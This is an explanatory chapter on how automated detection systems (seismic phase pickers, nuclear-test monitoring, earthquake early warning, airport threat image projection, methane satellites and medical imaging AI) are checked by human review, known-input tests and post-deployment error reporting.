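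## Seismic detection with and without time for human review

Air defence crews had a minute or less to check a track before they fired. Seismologists use one kind of sensor both to look for secret nuclear tests and to warn of earthquakes. Analysts looking for tests can spend days correcting what software has detected, but an earthquake warning has to go out within seconds.

### From ground motion to a location

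An earthquake or explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side and usually do more damage. In the upper crust, P waves travel at about 6 km/s and S waves at about 3.5 km/s. The gap between their arrivals therefore grows by 1/3.5 − 1/6, or 0.119 seconds, for every kilometre they travel, which gives

distance in km = 8.4 × gap in seconds.

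A gap of five seconds between the P and S waves means the source is 42 km from the seismometer, in an unknown direction. Circles drawn around three stations, each with a radius equal to that station's distance from the source, meet at the source. In practice, software searches for the place, depth and time that best fit the arrival times at all stations, much as plant software fits one plant state to the readings from many flow meters.

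A person or a program first marks when each wave arrives, which seismologists call picking. Older rule-based software compares the average motion over the last second or so with the average over a longer period, and makes a pick when the ratio passes a threshold. A passing lorry can also trigger a pick, so a second program, the associator, looks for groups of picks whose times fit a single source.

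PhaseNet, a neural network that Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza published in 2019, was trained on arrival times that analysts had picked in northern California. It takes 30 seconds of ground motion in three directions, at 100 readings a second, and estimates the probability that each reading is a P arrival, an S arrival or noise. It picks an arrival where the probability of one passes a set threshold.

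*Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (Kong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three learned pickers on four small networks that monitor hydraulic fracturing. None of the pickers had extra training for those sites. The table gives the range across the four networks for P waves, treating analysts' picks as correct.

| Picker | Analysts' picks found | Software's picks that match an analyst's |
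|---|---|---|
| EQTransformer | 9–49% | 88–94% |
| PhaseNet | 37–81% | 65–83% |
| PhaseNO | 70–93% | 33–58% |

Unlike the other two, PhaseNO processes data from all the stations together. When Kong and colleagues gave it one station at a time on the first network, it made almost three times as many P picks, and the share that matched an analyst's fell from 48% to 15%. Data from quiet neighbouring stations had kept it from picking local noise.

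Many of the picker's apparent false alarms were also real. Kong and colleagues grouped the picks into events and, for each network, inspected 100 that were missing from the analysts' catalogue. Even on the two worst networks, about 40% were small earthquakes. The reviewers knew that the software had proposed them, which may have made the reviewers more willing to judge the events real, but an incomplete catalogue clearly makes a sensitive picker look worse than it is.

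PhaseNet does much worse on earthquakes thousands of kilometres away, whose waves arrive with lower frequencies and different shapes. Ma, Wang and colleagues report in *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) that the Californian version had a hit rate of 4% on such P waves. Retraining it on distant earthquakes raised the hit rate to 35%, and a network 120 times larger reached 43%. The test was strict, since a pick had to fall within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's. The researchers also supplied data for one direction of motion instead of three, which may have lowered the original version's hit rate. Every test recording contained an arrival, so the results don't show how often the networks pick an arrival in pure noise.

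*Recovering Sub-threshold S-wave Arrivals in Deep Learning Phase Pickers via Shape-Aware Loss* (2025) describes S waves that look obvious to an analyst but score below the model's detection threshold, even when the model has picked the P wave on the same recording perfectly. An analyst who has the recording and a few minutes can correct these misses.

### Ten days to review a nuclear-test alarm

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. By the end of 2025, the network had 293 certified stations of 321 planned, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most are seismic, and the others detect sound in the ocean or atmosphere, or sample the air for radioactive material.

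Software issues event lists one, four and six hours after the signals arrive, adding late data each time. Analysts then correct the six-hour list, search for events it missed, and check one another's work. *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, by Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, gives a ten-day target for the reviewed bulletin and says the target will shrink to two days once the test-ban treaty is in force.

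The analysts change a great deal:

- **Rejected events.** In the data used by Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, experts rejected more than 58% of automatic events.
- **Added events.** Between January 2010 and November 2022, analysts added 167,966 events that the six-hour list lacked, about 36 a day. These made up 27% of all the events they saved, as Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*. Most were small.
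- **Changed arrivals.** At one class of station in 2023, analysts re-timed 42% of arrivals, changed the wave type of 33% and detached 14% from the event to which software had assigned them, according to Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*. One arrival can fall into several of these groups.

Reviewing the software's proposals is not enough, because the added events were not among them. Ali and Alamneh estimate in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that without the search for missed events, the final bulletin, which has stricter entry rules, would lose about 17% of its contents.

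Many false events arise because the associator considers only the stations that detected something. It can combine unrelated signals from three distant stations into an earthquake that nearer stations should also have recorded. An analyst notices that the nearer stations detected nothing. If three of them were working and each had an 80% chance of detecting the event, the chance that all three would miss it is only 0.8%, assuming their misses are independent.

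Cohen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a score for how well an event explains which stations detected a signal and which did not. A simple classifier uses the score to flag events that are probably false, and an analyst can see which stations counted against an event. In a year of test data, a version described in *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* flagged more than 72% of the false events and 5% of the valid ones. If 58% of 1,000 automatic events are false, it would flag about 418 false events and 21 valid ones. Analysts could reasonably leave the flagged events until last, but deleting them would be risky because one of the 21 valid events might be an explosion the network is meant to detect.

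The CTBTO's main machine-learning aid is NET-VISA, which replaces the associator but not the picker. It learns from the analysts' past bulletins how often each station detects an event of a given size and distance, and how large the timing errors usually are. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections, and keeps an event only if the detections are more probable with it than without it. Since 2018, analysts have used its list to find events the older program missed.

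NET-VISA has so far reduced misses much more than false events. In the year to July 2019, its automatic list contained 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for the older program. But 53% of the events on its list were not in the final bulletin, only slightly better than the older program's 56%. In 2025, a working group of member states approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts. The analysts should then have fewer events to build from scratch, but about as many to reject. Any reduction in their work would help, since at least 20% of it exceeds the team's capacity and often requires two outside helpers, according to Qorbani and colleagues.

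A model trained on the analysts' bulletins can also inherit their blind spots, so someone has to test the analysts too. In September 2024, the CTBTO compared three days of its reviewed bulletin with a second version that analysts produced independently several weeks later. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues describe the result in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*:

| Events in the second version | Number | Also in the original bulletin | Target |
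|---|---|---|---|
| All | 238 | 90.3% | 98% |
| Magnitude 3.5 and above | 169 | 92.3% | 98% |
| Magnitude 4.0 and above | 63 | 96.8% | 98% |

The original bulletin also had 36 events that the second version lacked, 14% of its total. Small events therefore remain in doubt even when experts have days to review the data. The two versions disagreed on only three events of magnitude 4.0 or above. That magnitude corresponds to an explosion of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 kilotons in hard rock if nobody tries to muffle it, so the disagreements mostly concern very small explosions.

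### Twenty-two seconds of warning

Earthquake early warning works because the P wave travels faster than the S wave, and data travel faster than both. Suppose an earthquake begins near the surface, 10 km from a seismometer and 100 km from a town. At 6 km/s, the P wave reaches the seismometer after 1.7 seconds. Software needs another five seconds to estimate the location and magnitude, so the alert goes out at 6.7 seconds. At 3.5 km/s, the S wave reaches the town after 28.6 seconds, which leaves about 22 seconds to get under a table or stop a train.

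If a person checked the alert before it went out, the town would get that much less warning. People close to the epicentre get no warning even without this check, because the S wave reaches them before the alert does. Each second of checking extends this blind zone outward by 3.5 km.

| Human check | Warning in the town | Radius of the blind zone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 seconds | 23 km |
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 58 km |
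| 30 seconds | None; the alert comes 8 seconds late | 128 km |

Real systems often take longer than five seconds because they wait for data from several stations. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, sent its first message about a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in Nevada 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began (ShakeAlert, 2024). By then the shaking had spread 58 km. Carson City, 63 km away, got about two seconds of warning, and Reno got about six. A five-second human check would have delayed the alert until after the shaking reached Carson City.

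### An earthquake that did not happen

Almost a year later, on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false report of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre, received phone alerts telling them to drop and take cover. Fang (2025) reported in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* that the USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later.

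The software had not relied on a single bad instrument. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a preliminary analysis, it used data from five stations:

- Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the centres that process ShakeAlert's data.
- One had a faulty seismometer.
- One, in a built-up area, reacted to local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

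In The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory said that a faulty power system at one station had played a part in the false alert. A ShakeAlert scientist in Berkeley said that the software should have discarded the bad data but did not.

Requiring several stations to agree protects against false alerts only if the stations fail independently, as with any two sensors or voting among duplicates. Suppose each station produces a strong false signal in one ten-second interval out of 1,000. The chance that five given stations do so in the same interval is (1/1,000)⁵, or one in a million billion. If one fault can set off three of them, only three independent failures are needed, and the chance rises a millionfold to (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. If the broken seismometer was already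 producing false signals a tenth of the time, the chance rises another hundredfold.

The five votes ShakeAlert counted came from only three causes. A better rule would count stations that share a communications link as one vote, at least until other stations confirm them. Software could also check, as the treaty analysts do, whether working stations nearby had detected nothing. Both checks run in a fraction of a second once the data are in, but either may have to wait for a more distant station to report, which widens the blind zone where the network is sparse.

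Other systems have misjudged the size of real earthquakes. On 16 October 2026, Japan's Meteorological Agency warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the largest ever recorded. The actual earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, barely perceptible in Japan, and the agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). The system had also misplaced the epicentre.

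In August 2026, a Chinese institute issued a magnitude 7.7 alert for a magnitude 4.7 earthquake. *False alarm* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the institute's estimate was 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, but doing so in every real earthquake would widen the blind zone, where shaking arrives before the alert, by 7 km.

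### The alerts that never came

Being too cautious about sending alerts can do far more harm than a false alert. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in ordinary phones and reach countries with no national warning system, such as Venezuela (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*). The service was running in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m. That earthquake and a second large one the same day killed more than 55,000 people in Türkiye and Syria.

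Google's software first estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases over 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. Google has two levels of alert, and only the higher one, "Take Action", sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. Google told the BBC in 2025 that it had sent 469 of these alerts for the first earthquake, although about ten million people were close enough to qualify. About half a million people got the lower-level alert, which was unlikely to wake anyone.

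The difficulty is partly physical, because early data from a huge earthquake can look much like data from a moderate one. The break runs along the fault at roughly 3 km/s, so after five seconds only about 15 km of a fault hundreds of kilometres long has moved. ShakeAlert's first estimate was also too low for the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024. It put the magnitude at 5.6 after 15 seconds, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*.

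Human review would not have helped in Türkiye. An expert with the same few seconds of data could hardly have done better, and waiting for more would have used up the warning time. The public had no alert to overrule either, since people whose phones stay quiet cannot know that a warning is missing. Residents of Carson City, by contrast, learned within a minute that their alert was false because the ground stayed still.

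### Supervising a system that cannot wait

People still oversee early warning, but they do so before and after each alert, mainly by choosing the alert threshold. According to State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the MyShake app warns of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more where people should feel at least weak shaking, while the government's emergency messages to phones require magnitude 5.0 and light shaking. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts in Oakland and Berkeley, where many people felt little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to the low threshold, so the system worked as its managers had set it. A higher threshold would spare people such alerts, but it would also block some that matter, because early estimates can be far too low.

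Engineers can also replay recorded data through revised software. When Google did this after the Turkish earthquakes, the new version produced ten million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million lower-level alerts for the first earthquake. This shows that the change fixed the known failure, but it is weaker evidence about the next large earthquake, because the engineers knew which earthquake the software had to detect. The replay should also include recordings of other large earthquakes, as well as months of ordinary noise and data from broken sensors to show how many false alerts the more sensitive version would send.

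Cancellation messages come too late to change what people do in the first seconds, but they let railways know that trains may restart, and they stop a false report from spreading. USGS took several minutes to send a cancellation and Japan took eight. Both could have been faster, since in both cases instruments near the supposed epicentre should have shown within a minute or so that no such earthquake was under way.

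Public review is the slowest check. ShakeAlert publishes a summary after each message, and a person reviews those for magnitude 4.0 and above. The summary of the false alert appeared within about five minutes. It had no true epicentre to compare with the alert's, but still listed about seven seconds of warning for Carson City. That figure is the distance to the city divided by 3.5 km/s, as if the alert had gone out the instant the ground moved. On 10 December, five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to ask why several stations had reported shaking and what safeguards existed. In its January account, the USGS named the faulty stations and promised to change how the software handles false signals, but it did not say which safeguard failed or how many independent stations the new rules will require.

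The New York Times reported that this was ShakeAlert's first false alert since public warnings began in October 2019. One false alert in six years is a good record for a system that nobody can check in time, but a system that rarely issued warnings could easily have a low count too. A fair review would also count the strong earthquakes for which people got no alert or got one too late.

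## Testing with known inputs and learning from recorded errors

Someone who cannot judge whether a single alarm is correct can still find out how often alarms are correct. This is usually done with a known-input test, in which a tester gives the system or the operator a case with a known answer and records the response. An airport can send an employee through the checkpoint with a fake bomb, and a gas company can open a valve while a satellite passes overhead. The test covers different parts of the chain from sensor to decision depending on where the known case enters. A fake bomb in a suitcase tests the scanner, the detection software and the screener together, while a picture of a bomb added to the screen tests only the screener.

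### Stored weapons in real bags

Many airports test screeners throughout the day with threat image projection (TIP), software that merges a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a randomly chosen passenger bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the software inserted one. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

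TIP also helps keep screeners alert. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less inclined to report one. Real bombs are very rare, but TIP and tests with fake weapons together raise the prevalence of targets to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues. Screeners also get regular feedback, which may help their motivation.

European rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP hit rate is too low, so the score has to be fair to individuals. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They calculated the score's reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck with easy or hard images. If a test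 has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Doubling the number of images would raise it to 0.82. Test experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, for decisions that affect a person's job. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 images. In the last six months of the study, it would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. By then most screeners were finding over 90% of the images, so their scores hardly differed. They may have become better at the job or learned the roughly 1,000 images the airport stored for each type of machine.

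The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better, but TIP hit rates were generally higher than the covert-test rate. TIP scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or periods, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

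TIP did not measure false alarms at this airport, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, including many that screeners had rejected for oversized liquids or electronics left inside. The machines also had no explosives detector. To learn how screeners treat a detector's alarms, an airport would have to insert some bomb images with a red alarm frame and some without.

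The same records can show how working conditions affect screeners. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used 642,035 TIP decisions to compare screening at the checkpoint with screening in a quiet room elsewhere. The odds of finding the weapon were about 11% higher in the quiet room. The odds fell as a session went on, and fell faster when screeners had more bags to inspect per minute. These effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners.

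### Bombs that pass through shoes

Threat image projection (TIP) software places the stored weapon at random, so it sometimes makes an impossible picture, such as a bomb that passes through the heel of a shoe. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport. They judged that 24% contained such visual errors and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of the images of packed bags.

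TIP could make security worse if screeners learned to spot flaws in the projected images instead of weapons. The same researchers tested this with 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Screeners found a weapon about 6.5 percentage points more often when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

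Easy bags distort the score much more. When the researchers left out images of sparsely filled bags and trays, the hit rate dropped by about ten points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so airports could make the test more realistic by inserting more weapons into images of cluttered bags. They would still need covert tests, because only those check the scanner and the hand search. Screeners who see threats only through TIP may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has inserted nothing.

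### Releasing gas under a satellite

Most tests of methane detectors treat an analyst's verdict on the image as the right answer, so a leak that the analyst cannot see never counts as a miss. A controlled release avoids this problem because a meter on the ground records how much gas is escaping. In 2021 and 2022, Stanford University researchers released methane at known rates while Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites passed over.

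Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran the UN's model for these satellites on the resulting images, 17 with a release and six without. The model found every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour, and it raised no false alarms. Its 79% hit rate in the larger test covers only plumes that analysts could see, so it must find a smaller share of all leaks. A satellite image without a plume is weak evidence that a site has no leak of one tonne an hour.

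Six images without gas are too few to measure the false alarm rate, so the researchers also ran the model on 10,434 images of many kinds of landscape. It raised an alarm on 9% of them. A much stricter threshold would lower the false alarm rate to 1% but also reduce the hit rate to 58%.

The UN frequently retrains the model on all its data, so the version in daily use is not the one that the researchers tested. Repeating the test on the stored release images after each retraining would take little effort, but the results would be valid only if nobody had added those images to the training data.

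### Test objects and seeded faults

Hospitals test scanners with phantoms, objects whose contents the staff know exactly. A container of water should read zero on the scale CT uses for X-ray absorption, and a block for testing mammography machines contains specks and fibres of known sizes. Scanning a phantom can reveal that a detector is badly calibrated even when its pictures look crisp.

Scanning a plastic cylinder is a weaker test of learned reconstruction, because a network trained on human anatomy may process the cylinder quite differently from a patient. A clean image of the cylinder doesn't show that the network would preserve a small tumour. A closer test is to add a simulated lesion to a real patient's raw measurements and check whether it appears in the reconstructed image. The anatomy is then real, though the simulated lesion may be easier or harder to reconstruct than a real one.

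Plant engineers can seed a fault by applying a known pressure to a sensor and checking whether the alarm sounds, which tests everything from the sensor to the control room. Testing the backup level switch at Texas City this way before the start-up could have revealed that it didn't work. Regular tests matter because a safety device can fail without anyone noticing. If a sensor fails once in ten years on average and technicians test it once a year, each failure lasts about six months before they find it, so the sensor is out of action 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4%.

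Engineers can also add artificial faults to recorded data, which is safer and lets them try hundreds. They should include slow faults, because a detector that retrains often can miss gradual drift and still get a perfect score on a test that contains only sudden jumps.

### How many tests are enough

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

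(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

So 300 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of 1%, and a single failure would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. The first row applies to the Stanford releases. Since 13 of the 17 were below 2 tonnes an hour, at most four were above 3. Finding all four is compatible with missing half of all such leaks, although the model's results on thousands of other images make that very unlikely. The model found five of the 13 smaller releases, which is compatible with a hit rate between 14% and 68%.

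Field testing is impractical for very rare failures. For 99% of Patriot's missile labels to have been correct during the 2003 campaign in Iraq, the system could have mislabelled only about one friendly sortie in 450,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 1.35 million sorties without an error, about 33 times as many as the coalition flew. Simulation can supply that many sorties, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

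The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases in which the system will be used. Three hundred pictures of the same bomb are closer to one trial than to 300. A leak detector that made no errors in 3,000 trials over desert may still fail over forest, so testers need enough trials in each condition that could affect the system's accuracy.

### Monitoring after the software goes into use

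The correct answer for an ordinary case can also become known, but often only years later. When a patient develops symptoms, doctors may discover a cancer that the software missed. By then the software may have changed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of US radiology AI devices had received a new software version since approval. Without a record of which version processed each scan, a hospital may blame the current version for an old error.

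Small hospitals may also wait a long time for enough outcomes. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 85%, a clinic would need records of about 680 cancers from before the change and 680 from after it. The MASAI trial found about eight cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, the clinic would have to screen about 86,000 women in each period.

The share of cases that raise an alarm is available at once, and monitoring it can reveal a large increase in false alarms, but it can miss a large loss of real detections. Suppose that software normally flags 10% of scans and that 1% of patients have the disease. If a new scanner makes the software flag 14%, the change will be obvious after about 1,000 scans. But if the share of diseased patients it flags falls from 90% to 50% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the overall share of flagged scans falls by only 0.4 percentage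 points, which is well within the normal variation for 1,000 scans.

Staff can check an update to the AI software within hours by rerunning it on stored scans with known outcomes. A new scanner needs a different test, because the old one made the stored scans. Staff can scan the same phantom, or some of the same patients, on both machines and compare the results. They may need to make similar comparisons after scanner updates. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 399 AI products in the US that belong to imaging systems, a quarter of the total. Many of these reduce noise or reconstruct the image, so an update from the scanner's manufacturer can change the images that another company's tumour detector receives.

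Following up only flagged cases makes software look better than it is. Suppose 100 of the people it screens have early cancer, and it flags 70 of them. The hospital examines everyone flagged, and symptoms reveal five of the 30 missed cancers. The software then seems to have found 70 of 75 cancers, or 93%, when it found only 70%.

The remedy is to follow up a random sample of unflagged cases. Checking a tenth of the 9,430 unflagged people would find about three cancers, which suggests 30 misses in total. But the check could easily find one cancer or six by chance, which would change the estimated hit rate to 88% or 54%. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the check over several years. It could also sample more heavily among people whose scores were just below the threshold and correct for this in the calculation. When a definitive test is risky, such as a pancreatic biopsy, researchers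 have to wait and look for later diagnoses in medical records.

### Reports to the FDA

US manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI-enabled devices. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. Most were about a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so the reports contain little about software that reads scans.

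All of the reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Both deaths in the data were apparently unrelated to the device. In another case, software that analyses blood flow in the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software.

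In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health searched the FDA's records and found no adverse-event reports or recalls for ten categories of stand-alone software. These categories cover 244 products, including many that detect cancer or prioritise urgent scans. Every detector misses some targets, so these products cannot all be free of errors. Hardian Health concludes that neither users nor manufacturers are reporting the errors. A long list of reports can be a good sign, because it can mean that a manufacturer reports even small problems, as the maker of one radiotherapy program in Hardian Health's data had done more than 90 times.

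There are fewer recalls than adverse-event reports, and the figures depend on the counting method. Ross, Sharfstein, Dai and their colleagues (2025) counted each recall of each device separately and found 182 recalls for 60 AI-enabled devices by November 2024, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Healthcare Dive reported that about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Fraser and Caiani followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days.

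Both teams linked recalls to missing clinical evidence. In the 2026 study, devices without information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Recalls also don't measure diagnostic accuracy. Manufacturers have recalled AI-enabled devices for visible faults such as flipped images and cracked probe handles.

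### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events, draws heavily on press coverage. Its entry on the Navy F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, *Incident 445*, rests on four reports from news outlets and a think tank. Two of those reports begin with a different case, the British Tornado. According to the entry's summary, the battery belonged to the Navy and an operator fired after the system misidentified the jet. But according to John Hawley, the launcher fired automatically at a false track.

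The entry lists AI as the main cause and classifies the case under "lack of capability or robustness", a label that software assigned. Patriot's classifier followed rules written by engineers, as did MCAS in the 737 MAX case, which the database lists as a similar incident. The entry helps researchers find the case, but it omits the radar data, the classification criteria, the launcher settings and the number of aircraft that Patriot had labelled correctly, so nobody could use it to estimate an error rate or fix the fault.

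### Why hidden errors go unreported

A plane crash makes the news even if nobody yet knows the cause. But when software misses a tumour that no radiologist can see, the result looks correct at the time. The miss is reported only if the cancer later surfaces, someone checks what the software did with the old scan, and that person considers the miss reportable and files the form. Suppose, hypothetically, that software misses 100 cancers. If half surface while the old scan is still on record, doctors look back in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of those doctors file a report, the FDA receives one report. By contrast, someone with a glucose monitor can repeat a strange reading within minutes.

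Some failures can be detected only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's risk of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers provide quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

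Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that existing reports also lack a denominator, the number of times that people used the device, and rarely separate the AI from the hardware or the user. A useful report on a sensor-based system would therefore contain:

- the original sensor data, or at least the rendering and the settings that produced it;
- the software versions of the sensor, the processing and the detector;
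- the detector's score, its alarm threshold, and what the operator saw and did;
- the ground truth, with the method and date of the test that established it;
- the number of cases that the same version processed in the same period, and how staff chose the ones they checked.

Few doctors could assemble all this for one missed tumour. The software could save most of it automatically with every scan, so a doctor who discovers an error years later would only need to add the diagnosis.
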